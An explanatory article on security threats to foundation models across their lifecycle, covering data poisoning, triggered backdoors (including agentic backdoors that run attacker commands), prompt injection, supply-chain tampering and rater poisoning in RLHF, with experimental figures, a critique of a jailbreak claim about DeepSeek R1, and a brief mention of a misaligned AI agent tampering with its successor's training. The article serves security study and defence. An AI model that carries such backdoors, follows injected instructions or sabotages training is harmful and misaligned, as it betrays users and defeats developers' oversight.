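# How foundation models can be infiltrated: security threats across the lifecycle and through connected models, systems and institutions

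## What is a foundation model, and how can an attacker get into one?

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people adapt to many different uses. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term because such a model is incomplete by itself but serves as the common base for search engines, coding assistants, medical software and other products. Because many products share a few such models, an attacker who secretly changes one can affect people who have never heard of the model. Infiltration here means any unauthorised influence on a model or access to it, including the data it learns from and the systems it runs on. The points where an attacker could get in make up the model's attack surface, which spans its whole lifecycle, from the collection of training data to when the owner shuts it down.

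### From web text to a bank's code

Suppose a company trains a model on text and public code collected from the web, and a bank later installs that model. The first and largest round of training, called pretraining, produces the model's *weights*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes weights as the strengths of the connections between a model's small processing units, which the training algorithm adjusts whenever the model makes a mistake. The file the bank installs consists mostly of these weights, stored as numbers. GPT-3, a model from 2020, had 175 billion of them.

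An attacker can already act at this point, through *data poisoning*. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines this as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data. For example, a stranger publishes code containing a careless password check and hopes the company will collect it.

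The next stage, post-training, uses example answers and human ratings to turn the raw model into a coding assistant. Poisoned data in this stage or an earlier one may leave a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only under a particular condition, called the *trigger*. For example, the assistant might write sound code for everyone else but omit a security check when one bank's name appears in the project files. As Vassilev and colleagues point out, a trigger has to be rare in normal use, or people would notice the odd behaviour.

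A software vendor then obtains the weights, packages them as a product and sells it to the bank. The files have now crossed several *trust boundaries*, points where data, files or control pass between parties that trust each other to different degrees. When the bank loads a file that the vendor took from a public website, it relies on the work of people it has never vetted.

The bank's programmers connect the assistant to their code repository and to a terminal, where it can run commands. That makes it an *agent*, a program that takes actions towards a goal someone else has set. Asked to repair a failing test, it opens files, edits them and runs the test again without asking permission for every step. It also becomes vulnerable to *prompt injection*, in which the model treats an attacker's text as an instruction. A comment in an outside library might contain an instruction for AI tools to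 send the project's passwords elsewhere, and the assistant might follow it. This is called indirect prompt injection because the text arrives in a document and not from the user. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, trace the problem to natural language serving as data, instruction and plan at once. They distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking, which usually means getting a model to break its safety rules.

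Security engineers classify the damage by which of three properties it violates. *Confidentiality* means only people with permission can see sensitive information, so someone who copies the weights or the bank's customer records violates it. *Integrity* means the system has no secret or unauthorised changes, so the backdoor violates it. *Availability* means the system works when people need it, so a flood of junk requests that locks out the bank's programmers violates it.

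The definition of integrity above, from *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), concerns modification. Vassilev and colleagues define integrity violations more broadly, as anything that forces a system to misperform in line with the attacker's objective. That includes prompt injection, which changes no weights, so the bank's assistant can be made to serve an attacker's objective even when its model file is untouched.

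### Eight stages, or thirty-two

Natanzi and Tang divide the lifecycle into eight stages. The table combines their attacker types and vulnerabilities with the bank's case. The last column is an inference from where each change ends up (in weights, a file, a stored note or one conversation), not a measurement.

| Stage | Who can reach it | What they can change | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
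| Data collection | Anyone who publishes material that the developer collects; data suppliers | The documents and code from which the model learns | As long as developers reuse the dataset; after training, in the weights too |
| Pretraining | Staff, intruders in the training systems, and anyone whose data got through | The weights, including hidden backdoors | Potentially the life of the model and of products adapted from it |
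| Post-training | People who write or rate examples; anyone allowed to fine-tune the model | How the assistant follows instructions and what it refuses | Until someone retrains it or restores an earlier version |
| Packaging and supply chain | Anyone who can tamper with model files, add-ons or the software that loads them | The files themselves, or code that runs alongside them | Until each user replaces the bad copy |
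| Retrieval and memory | Anyone whose text enters the document store or the assistant's saved notes | What the model receives as background to a question | Across sessions, until someone deletes the entry |
| Prompting and inference (the model's ordinary use) | Users, and authors of text that the application passes to the model | The answer at hand | Usually one conversation |
| Tool and agent execution | Anyone who controls a web page, repository, tool description or tool result | Actions such as edits, commands and messages | The influence may end with the task; a sent message or merged code stays |
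| Deployment and maintenance | Operators, insiders, and intruders in the update channel | Settings, permissions, logs and the installed version | Until someone notices and reverses it |

Complete outsiders can reach the stage in the table's first row, where the effects of an attack may last longest. They may not need much material, since Banerjee and Aarne cite the finding that 250 malicious documents can plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Changes that look short-lived can also persist, because an injected instruction can make the assistant save it in its notes, and it then returns in a later session. Repairs therefore vary widely in the work they require. According to Natanzi and Tang, some incidents call for deleting or quarantining a memory, others for retraining or withdrawing a model.

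The lifecycle can also be divided into fewer or more than eight stages. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide to security controls, uses four phases (design, develop, deploy, operate) and warns that a gap in any of them can undermine the whole system. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) uses 32 stages, with six for data, nine for the model, five for distribution and twelve for the application. The count follows from its rule that a new stage begins when the security problem changes because different attackers can reach the activity, different artifacts (such as a dataset or a weights file) are exposed, or a different form of access leads to them.

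Their worked example splits post-training into two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from pairs of instructions and responses, and the danger comes from the people who curate those pairs. In what they call alignment, the model learns from rankings of answers, often through a reward model, which is a second model that scores the first one's output. Here the danger comes from the raters and whoever trains the reward model. Natanzi and Tang treat both as one stage. The finer division would help if the bank's vendor were trying to trace an unwanted behavior to its source, because the rankings could be corrupted even if the instruction pairs were clean.

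The rule also identifies activities that workflow diagrams tend to obscure. Updates are a separate stage because they spread automatically, often without review, through a channel the customer already trusts. Retirement is also a separate stage because old access keys may still work, and a stranger may claim the abandoned name of a withdrawn model. If the bank's software still fetched its assistant by that name, it would fetch the stranger's file. Batzolis and colleagues also draw a loop from the last layer back to the first, because user ratings can become training data for the next version. A dishonest customer can therefore use ratings to influence the training of a model that other customers will use.

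The number 32 is not definitive. Batzolis and colleagues derived their stages from earlier frameworks, security research and governance documents, not from measured attacks, and they call the rule a guiding heuristic. Fine divisions take effort to maintain. They are worth it mainly when someone must decide who checks what, or must ask, as these researchers do, why regulators demand most of their evidence late in the lifecycle. Eight stages are enough to follow the bank's assistant.

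### Why nobody can read the behaviour off the code

If the bank had bought an ordinary accounting program, people would have written its instructions, so a backdoor would consist of specific lines in its files. Those lines might be very hard to find, but a reviewer with the source code could read the instructions that determine what the program does and compare them with last month's version.

A foundation model has no such lines. Bommasani and colleagues describe its behaviour as "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed". Engineers write the training procedure, which repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to fit the data. Even if the company published all the code its staff wrote, the bank could not look up what the assistant does when it sees the bank's name. This matters for security because, according to Banerjee and Aarne, a tool can flag an altered line of code, whereas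 poisoned examples become part of what the model has learned and leave no obvious trace.

Some tampering is easy to detect. If someone crudely sets weights to zero or adds random noise to them, developers can compare the model with snapshots they saved during training. This comparison is less useful against poisoned data, which affects the snapshots too. Researchers can also test a model's answers and probe its weights, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still describes the inner workings of models as poorly understood.

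The bank faces the security problems of ordinary software as well as those of the model itself. Conventional programs load the weights, pass text to the model and carry out the resulting commands, and Natanzi and Tang note that a model repository can include code that runs at load time.

### One flaw, many products

An attacker might target the model rather than the bank because a foundation model can become a single point of failure for everything built on it. Bommasani and colleagues made this point in 2021 by comparing foundation models with operating systems, the software on which a computer's other programs run. Even a carefully written program can be compromised through a flaw in the operating system. The model under the bank's assistant might also support an insurer's claims tool and a hospital's record search, so one attack could affect all three. In an early experiment close to the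 bank's case, Schuster and colleagues, whom the 2021 report cites, poisoned a code-completion system built on GPT-2 with only a few malicious files, after which it suggested insecure code.

A shared layer, such as an operating system or a foundation model, can usually be protected better than any one product that depends on it, and a well-defended base model could pass its robustness on to the products. Bommasani and colleagues call this a security choke point, but add that application makers would still have to secure their own part, just as a secure operating system does not make a badly written program safe.

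The analogy with an operating system is weaker in two ways. First, adapted models are less certain to inherit a flaw than the analogy suggests. The 2021 report states that they blindly inherit any flaw, but its chapter on interpretability says that nobody knows how far models adapted from the same foundation model share the same mechanisms. Whether a backdoor survives a vendor's own training therefore has to be tested case by case. Second, flaws can be harder to repair, which favours the attacker. The maker of an operating system can send out a fix, but a developer cannot recall weights released to the public, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* stresses. Some vendors may go on selling the old copy for years.

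What an inherited flaw can do depends on the powers of the product. Natanzi and Tang give a public chatbot without tools medium priority and a coding assistant with repository and terminal access high priority, even if the same model runs in both. They write the risk of a deployment as

R = f(E, F, I, D, O),

where E is exposure (how many users, documents and tools can reach the system), F how feasible the attack is, I its impact, D the maturity of the defences and O observability, meaning how well the organisation could reconstruct events afterwards. The function f has no stated form, so the formula works as a checklist and yields no actual number. It does explain why the bank cannot simply adopt the risk rating that someone else gave to the bare model.

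### What attackers want, and who they are

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish two aims an attacker might have. *Sabotage* makes a model less capable, less reliable or more expensive to run. *Subversion* makes the model serve the attacker. A sabotaged coding assistant would write poor code, so programmers would complain, and standard performance tests catch this fairly easily. A subverted one might write excellent code nearly all the time, so the same tests could miss it.

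Some kinds of subversion are more serious and harder to find than others. A steady political slant is the mildest and the easiest to find, since it turns up whenever someone asks about politics. Backdoors are harder to find because they do nothing until the trigger appears. A secret loyalty would be the hardest to find, because the model would pursue the attacker's interests across many situations, without a trigger, and hide that it was doing so. Backdoors are already feasible, but secret loyalties are still a forecast. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of their time lacked the awareness and independence for them, though they expected this could change soon.

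They illustrate subversion with a story set in 2028. Chinese intelligence officers break into an AI company, learn how it filters its training data, and fill public repositories with code that will pass the filter. The resulting coding agent plants subtle bugs only when it detects signs of American software, and rarely enough that they look like normal errors. Banks, defence contractors and government agencies install the code it writes, and nobody finds out for nine months. The story is invented and is not evidence of how likely such an attack is, but it shows a problem that a table of stages can miss, which is that replacing the model would not repair the code it had already written.

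They name four kinds of attacker. Nation-states are the most likely. They have money, skilled teams and a record of attacks on industrial systems, though exposure would harm their diplomatic relations and risk retaliation. Insiders are moderately likely. A junior engineer has direct access to training data and weights, while an executive may have the authority to override the controls. A misaligned AI agent, whose goals differ from those its developers intended, might tamper with the training of its successor, though they again thought existing models were probably not capable enough. Terrorist organisations might well try, but small budgets and limited skills would probably confine them to crude poisoning of public data.

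This list sorts attackers by identity and motive. Batzolis and colleagues sort them by position, as outsiders, insiders, supply-chain intermediaries, or end users. The same attacker can act from several positions. A state, for example, could post poisoned code as an outsider, recruit an employee, or pressure the maintainer of a software library that the vendor depends on.

The first list leaves out criminals because Banerjee and Aarne argue that corrupting a leading model takes great skill and pays little compared with ransomware or data theft. They consider one exception, in which an attacker buys shares and then biases the models that financial firms use for trading signals to favour them, but they think this is too uncertain and conspicuous to attract many criminals. Their argument seems reasonable for attacks on the weights, but it is less convincing for the easier routes in the lower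 half of the table. An attacker can hide an instruction in a file without access to anyone's training run, and an assistant that holds a bank's passwords is a valuable target.

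## Can outsiders corrupt a model through the public data it is pretrained on?

Developers usually gather pretraining text by crawling, which means using a program to download web pages in bulk. Many rely on Common Crawl, a public archive of such downloads. Software then extracts the plain text from each page and filters out duplicates, spam and pages in unwanted languages. The remaining text is far too much for people to read. A stranger's text therefore becomes training data if it is on a page the crawler visits and passes the automatic checks.

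### Lapsed domains and well-timed edits

Data poisoning researchers long assumed that an attacker could change the training data, and studied what damage would follow. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) investigated whether an outsider could change the data in the first place, and found two ways to do it.

The first attack targets datasets that consist only of web addresses. Each user has to download the content separately because storing or republishing it would be too expensive or legally risky. If a domain name lapses, anyone can buy it and serve different content to later users. Carlini and colleagues checked ten image datasets in 2022 and found that $1,000 would buy control of 0.02% to 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. For LAION-400M and COYO-700M, two collections of captioned images, control of 0.01% of the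 images would have cost $60.

The second concerns Wikipedia, whose volunteers undo vandalism within a few minutes on average. The site periodically publishes a full copy of itself, made by a program that goes through the articles in a predictable order. An attacker can change an article just before the program reaches it, and the bad text stays in the copy even after a volunteer removes it from the site. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate from the 2023 work that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text this way.

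The remedies are fairly easy to apply. A dataset's maintainers can publish a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint, for each file so that users can tell when its content has changed. The maintainers of six of the ten datasets did so after Carlini and colleagues warned them, but harmless changes, such as resizing an image, also alter the hash. For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying the articles in random order or holding back recent edits. In 2023 they knew of no real attack on a dataset of this size.

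### Two hundred and fifty documents

Access to the training data is of little use to an attacker who would need to add an enormous amount of text. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Yiming Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that this share was enough to plant several kinds of backdoor. One that made the model write gibberish survived later training, while one that lifted its safety rules mostly did not. Zhang's team trained models of every size on the same amount of text, but developers normally train larger models on more, so the same percentage requires more poisoned text. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 0.1% is 260 million tokens.

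Souly and colleagues, a group from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and several universities and institutes, tested whether larger models take more poisoned documents to corrupt. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. For each of these eight set-ups, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data, and they trained every combination with three different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

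Each poisoned document began as ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then random tokens. A successful attack would make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input and behave normally otherwise. The researchers compared the perplexity (a score of how unpredictable a text is) of the model's output with and without the trigger. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a success because the text was noticeably degraded by then. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size.

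The documents averaged about 1,680 tokens, so for the largest model the poison came to:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

In the 12 billion tokens of the smallest model's standard run, the same documents made up 0.0035%, more than twenty times their share in the largest model's data, yet the attack worked about equally well. The backdoor also took hold after a similar number of poisoned documents in each model, however much clean text had come between them. Souly and colleagues suggest that although a larger model sees more clean text, which could dilute the poison, it also needs fewer examples to learn, which may offset the dilution. If the pattern holds for still larger models, growing datasets would help attackers by giving them more places to plant text without requiring them to plant more of it.

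The researchers chose gibberish partly because they could measure it without further training, but it is a crude result. For a subtler test, they took a half-trained public model, Pythia, with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the training data. When the researchers continued training with only clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened. The speed depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples, but three comparisons were not enough to explain why.

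Souly and colleagues also briefly fine-tuned poisoned Pythia models on German questions with English answers, which brought the attack's success rate close to zero. This probably overstates how well the defence would work in practice, since a developer would seldom know which behaviour to train away. The experiment shows that a few documents can plant a backdoor in a pretrained model, but it doesn't show that the backdoor would remain in the assistant a company sells, because none of the 72 models went through realistic post-training. The researchers say they did not demonstrate an end-to-end attack.

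### From a planted document to a command on someone's machine

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) extended the test to a working agent in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then used only clean data to train each model as a command-line agent, which turns a plain-language request into a command for the computer to run. This training used example answers, then pairs of better and worse answers, and finally rewards for completing tasks correctly. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server. The attacker can swap that program at any time, so a single memorised command lets them run different programs on the machine.

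They tried two triggers. One was a rare string of symbols that does not occur in ordinary text, so an attacker would have to put it somewhere the agent will read it. The other was a company's name inside a file path, which would appear on that company's machines without any action by the attacker. For each trigger, they wrote about 1,000 test requests and had the agent answer each one 32 times. The table gives the results after all the clean training, averaged over three runs.

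| Model size | Ordinary trigger: at least one success in 32 tries | Ordinary trigger: success per try | Rare trigger: at least one success in 32 tries | Rare trigger: success per try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Counting a request as a success if any of 32 tries works favors the attacker. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)³². A backdoor that works 1.8% of the time would therefore succeed at least once in about 44% of requests. The measured figure for the rare trigger was 10.5%, so the successes must have been concentrated in a minority of requests.

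Hu and colleagues defend the measure because a deployed agent meets the trigger many times, across many users, and the attacker needs only one success. That reasoning is fair for an attacker who wants to break into any of a thousand machines, but the success rate per try is the relevant figure for one who needs the agent to act at a particular moment. At 4 billion parameters, the choice of measure matters less for the ordinary trigger, which worked on about half of single tries.

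The clean post-training did little to remove the backdoor. For the 4-billion-parameter model and the ordinary trigger, the 32-try figure was 92.0% after the first stage of post-training and 92.7% after the last. It was lower before post-training because the model had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests. Models trained without poison never issued the attacker's command, and the poisoned models' scores on standard capability tests did not reveal the backdoor.

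The form of the poison made a large difference. Documents that imitated conversations with an assistant produced a weak backdoor, with 3.2% success in 32 tries for the ordinary trigger at 4 billion parameters. The 92.7% came from ordinary-looking technical prose that presented the association as a fact. Hu and colleagues suspect that clean training easily overwrites a pattern of response but not something the model has absorbed as knowledge. Whether or not they are right, this form of poison is a problem for defenders because ordinary prose is also harder to filter out.

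The 92.7% calls for some caution because Hu and colleagues tested the two triggers on different kinds of task. For the ordinary trigger they used set-up tasks, in which downloading and running a script is a natural step. For the rare trigger they deliberately excluded download and installation requests. This difference may explain part of the gap between the two triggers. They also tested the rare-trigger tasks with the trigger removed, and the agent issued the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of tries. For the ordinary trigger, they used general command-line tasks as the comparison rather than set-up tasks with a different name in the path, so it is less clear how closely that backdoor is tied to the one company. The results also varied a lot between runs, ranging from 24.4% to 83.5% across the three runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the ordinary trigger.

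### A fixed number or a fixed share?

The two papers seem to disagree, since Souly and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned documents matters and Hu and colleagues report a percentage. But the main experiments by Hu and colleagues cannot tell number and share apart. All their models trained on 100 billion tokens, so 0.1% always meant the same quantity of poison. In a further test with the rare trigger, they lowered the rate for the 4-billion model and kept the dataset the same size, which reduced both together:

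| Share of the data | Poisoned documents | At least one success in 32 tries | Success per try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 500,000 | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% | 0.07% |

(The figure of 500,000 is an inference from the other two rows. Each row is a single run, which is why the first differs from the average of 10.5% above.)

Smaller runs in the appendix test the question more directly because each model had a dataset suited to its size. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare trigger, the 0.6-billion model reached a success rate of 0.6% in 32 tries, and the 1.7-billion model reached 20.8%. The poison made up a larger share of the smaller model's data (0.07% against 0.025%), so share alone cannot explain the difference. This fits what Souly and colleagues found, although the same number of poisoned documents did not produce equal success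 either. The 20.8% is also more than double the best result from the three main runs at that size, which had about ten times as many poisoned documents. With only one run per setting, it would be unwise to infer a rule from these figures.

The figure of 250 documents does not carry over. Hu and colleagues tried it in five runs, which together covered all three sizes and both triggers, and the backdoor never appeared in the finished agent. This may be partly because their documents were shorter, averaging about 200 tokens compared with about 1,680 for Souly and colleagues. Their run with 2,500 documents is the closest match to the earlier attack in total poisoned tokens, and in that run the agent obeyed the trigger about once in 1,400 tries.

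The rest of the difference probably comes from the behaviours the backdoors were meant to produce. It is presumably easier to make a pretrained model break down when it encounters a trigger than to make it retain an exact command through three further stages of training. The papers are therefore compatible. The requirement may well stay nearly constant as models grow, but it differs for each kind of behaviour, and nobody has measured it properly for an agent that runs commands. The papers are also not fully independent of each other or of the 2024 study by Zhang's team, as Nicholas Carlini and Javier Rando worked on all three.

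### Getting past the filters

All of these pretraining experiments start with the poison already in the training data. A sceptic can object that getting it there is the hard part. Outsiders do not choose which pages a company crawls, and they cannot see most companies' filters, which might discard their text. Even text that passes the filters may end up in a portion of the data that the developer does not use.

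*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that a comment an attacker leaves on someone else's website will reach a model's training data. It assumes that the attacker posts comments as spammers do, without knowing which pages will be crawled. The chance is the product of three probabilities, estimated from Common Crawl and the published filters of Dolma 3, an open training set.

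- They found comment sections on 3.4% of about 182,000 crawled pages.
- The extraction software kept 71.9% of the comments they inserted into copies of those pages.
- Of the pages that were left, 28.8% passed the first set of filters, which look at things like length and repetition. Of those, 40.4% passed the check for English, and 47.1% of the remainder passed the check for quality. Together that is 5.5%.

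Multiplying these rates gives 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, so about 0.13% of the pages an attacker tries would end up poisoned in the final dataset. To get 250 poisoned pages into it, an attacker would have to try about 190,000, which is feasible with automated commenting. Pages with genuine comments passed the filters only slightly more often, at 7.2% compared with 5.5%, so the filters were not singling out the poison. They judge whole pages, so a good page can pass even with a poisoned comment on it.

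This is a good reply to the claim that filtering makes poisoning hopeless, but the estimate of 190,000 attempts is probably too low. The inserted comments averaged 37.5 words, or very roughly 50 tokens. If the amount of text matters, not just the number of pages, then matching the 420,000 tokens of Souly and colleagues would take some 8,400 surviving comments and more than six million attempts. Matching the half million documents behind the 92.7% figure would take nearly 400 million attempts, even if each comment were as effective as a whole document. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites, to avoid doing harm, so their estimate leaves out hidden spam protection. Companies' private filters may be stricter or laxer than Dolma 3's.

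Their method can also rule out a route. Online advertisements let strangers place text on other people's pages too, but they usually load after the page itself, so a crawler that saves only the original page misses them. Some datasets include web text that a language model has rewritten after filtering. In a test of such rewriting, the signal of the gibberish attack disappeared, while about two-thirds of the false claims remained. The gibberish attack, which needs the fewest documents in the laboratory, might therefore be among the easier ones to remove through processing.

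An attacker can, however, choose targets that improve the odds. Graf and colleagues point to languages with little text online, where the same number of comments would make up more of the data, and to open datasets, whose published filters let anyone test text against them in advance. They suggest that developers treat comments separately from a page's main text, give less weight to pages where anyone can post, and compare successive crawls to see what outsiders have added. These measures don't help much against an attacker who publishes whole pages of plausible prose. Many developers now also add a late phase of pretraining on selected high-quality text, and Hu and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether a backdoor planted earlier survives it.

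### Has anyone done it?

The best-known claim concerns R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In *Poison in the Pipeline*, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (February 2025) wrote that R1 had learned from a public repository of jailbreaks for more than 25 models. Pliny, a pseudonymous specialist in breaking models' safety rules, had compiled the repository. Their evidence was a prompt that mentioned Pliny and told the model to free itself as he had shown. Because the prompt worked without an internet connection, they concluded that the jailbreak must have come from the training data.

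That conclusion goes further than the evidence. R1 could have learned about Pliny from the many posts by and about him elsewhere. The prompt might also have worked with an invented name in place of his, because it was a good jailbreak. The post doesn't report testing it with such a name or on a model trained before the repository existed, though both checks would have been easy. It also doesn't report any examination of the training data. The post appeared on the blog of 0DIN, a vendor of AI security services, and was co-written by the person who wrote the repository. Even if the repository was in the data, this would hardly be a backdoor in the usual sense, because the prompt openly asked for the forbidden behaviour and there was no hidden condition. Banerjee and Aarne later stated as fact that Pliny had "successfully backdoored" R1, but their only source is the blog post, so their statement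 adds no evidence.

A similar claim by Pliny shows how easily prompt injection can be confused with the poisoning of training data. According to The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*, he said he had broken the safety rules of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max with instructions he had planted on the internet months earlier. By his own account, though, the model found them through its search tool. That is prompt injection, which requires no influence on training. It works as soon as the search engine lists the page and stops when somebody takes the page down. Text planted in training data has no effect until a model trained on it comes out, and deleting the page afterwards does not help.

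The same distinction matters for propaganda. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, counts the Russian-linked Pravda network among the prominent real cases of data poisoning. The network has placed manipulated material in open sources, including several language editions of Wikipedia. Hershkovitz writes that this material may end up in a model's training data or be retrieved when a chatbot searches the web. Evidence that the network placed the material does not show that it affected a trained model. If a chatbot repeats one of the network's claims, it could have learned the claim in training or found it online while answering. Asking again with search switched off would help to separate the two, though a model that still repeats the claim could have learned it from other outlets that carried the same story.

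Propaganda about a war or a politician also has to compete with everything else people have written on the subject. A backdoor avoids this difficulty because its rare trigger appears nowhere else in the training data, so nothing contradicts what the model learns about it from the poisoned documents. There is therefore no particular reason to expect 250 documents to be enough for propaganda.

The closest laboratory evidence is a second experiment by Graf and colleagues. They trained small models, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on web text that included a small amount of poisoned text praising one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then measured how often each model rated the favoured company as the more likely answer. With 0.1% poison, the 1.3-billion-parameter model did so 71.5% of the time, against 52.5% for a clean model. With 0.001% poison, the figure was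 still 63.7%. After ordinary fine-tuning on clean examples, the 19-point gap at 0.1% poison shrank to 2.6 points, which is hard to tell from noise with only 20 test questions for each pair of companies. The smallest model kept more of its bias, 7.4 points out of 18.6. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend, with larger models retaining more of the backdoor. Model size may affect a planted opinion differently from a triggered command, but the two teams also used different post-training, and no experiment has yet separated these explanations.

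## Can a model be corrupted through fine-tuning data and human feedback?

Post-training on clean data can weaken a backdoor that an attacker planted in the pretraining data, but the post-training stage also gives attackers a new chance to plant one. Its datasets are far smaller than a web crawl, and they directly shape how the assistant responds and what it refuses.

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers. Staff write some of the examples, and outside contractors often write others. Developers may also download public collections or have another model write the answers. Any of these sources can introduce an example that pairs a request containing a trigger with an answer that suits the attacker.

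Raters influence the assistant less directly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they pick the better of two answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. An algorithm then adjusts the assistant's weights so that its answers score higher with the reward model. A dishonest rater can pick the worse answer whenever the request contains a trigger.

Users whose chat ratings become training data can do the same. They write their own requests, so they could supply both the trigger and the dishonest rating.

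### A few dozen bad examples

Souly and colleagues, whose pretraining backdoor took 250 documents, ran a similar test on SFT. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present and to refuse them otherwise. Each training set contained harmless requests with normal answers, harmful requests with refusals, and an equal number of harmful requests with the trigger and a compliant answer. They varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the number of poisoned examples the attack needed hardly changed. The curve they fitted to the results was

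success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^b),

where n is the size of the dataset and b the number of poisoned examples. Solving it for a success rate of 80% gives about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The poisoned share falls from 3% to 0.034%, while the number rises by four. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the data about as well, so the curve is a summary of their runs and not a law.

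The researchers found the same pattern in GPT-3.5-turbo, an older model that they trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. It needed more poisoned examples than Llama to comply with harmful requests, and they couldn't tell why because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its method. When they trained it to switch from English to German, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, also made a large difference. Across the settings they tried, the number of poisoned examples needed ranged from 20 to 90.

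Ordinary performance tests would not have reliably revealed the poisoning. One poisoned Llama model complied with 96% of harmful requests when the trigger was present and with none when it was absent. Its score on a set of easy science questions fell from 95% to 75%, but the score of a model fine-tuned on the same amount of clean data fell further, to 50%.

### Dishonest raters

Rando and Tramèr (2023) ran an early test of an attack through human raters in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*. They used LLaMA-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, which are small and old by today's standards, and a public Anthropic dataset in which people had compared pairs of answers. They added a trigger to some of the requests and swapped the labels so that the rater appeared to prefer the more harmful answer. They aimed to create a universal backdoor, meaning that the trigger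 would unlock harmful answers on any topic.

Corrupting the reward model took few poisoned comparisons. When trained on clean data, the 7-billion-parameter reward model scored the safer answer higher in about 73% of test pairs. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons, or 212 of them, reduced this to 42.5% when the trigger was present. Without the trigger, the model was as accurate as before.

The assistant itself was much harder to corrupt. The backdoor appeared only when Rando and Tramèr poisoned about 5% of the comparisons, roughly 2,100. Raters judge answers only while the developer collects data for the reward model. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the assistant writes new answers and the reward model scores them, so the attacker can't write or label the harmful answer. Rando and Tramèr also suspect that RLHF tolerates some bad labels because honest raters often disagree.

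A share below 5% was enough in two cases. Poisoning 3% of the data worked when the researchers ran the reinforcement learning twice over the data, or when the attacker poisoned only requests about murder, though that narrower backdoor worked poorly on other topics. From the two-pass run, the researchers inferred that the share of poison matters more than the number of poisoned requests the model sees, because 3% seen twice had a weaker effect than 5% seen once, despite the greater number of exposures. This doesn't contradict Souly and colleagues, because repeating a poisoned example is different from adding a new one. All the runs also drew on one dataset, so the number of distinct poisoned examples rose with their share.

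They also found that SFT on the poisoned data did not produce a backdoor that worked on new requests, and concluded that reinforcement learning made the backdoor universal. Souly and colleagues later cast doubt on that conclusion by using SFT alone to create a backdoor that worked on harmful questions the model had not seen in training.

If 100 raters divided the work equally, one who cheated half the time could corrupt the reward model, but corrupting the assistant would take five who cheated all the time. The experiment assumed that nobody checks for dishonest labels and that the developer reuses the raters' requests in the reinforcement learning. Without that reuse, the trigger might never appear during that training. Searching the data for harmful requests would not expose the attack, because safety training needs such requests anyway.

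### Do larger models learn bad behaviour faster?

Unlike Souly and colleagues, who varied the amount of fine-tuning data, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) kept it constant and varied the model in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*. They fine-tuned 24 open models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples, of which up to 2% were poisoned. They used three kinds of poison: helpful answers to harmful requests; hostile commentary on Joe Biden, to imitate a news collection that leans one way by accident; and a backdoor that made the model write insecure code if the request mentioned the following year. They scored each model's behaviour from 0 to 1 and measured how much it had worsened.

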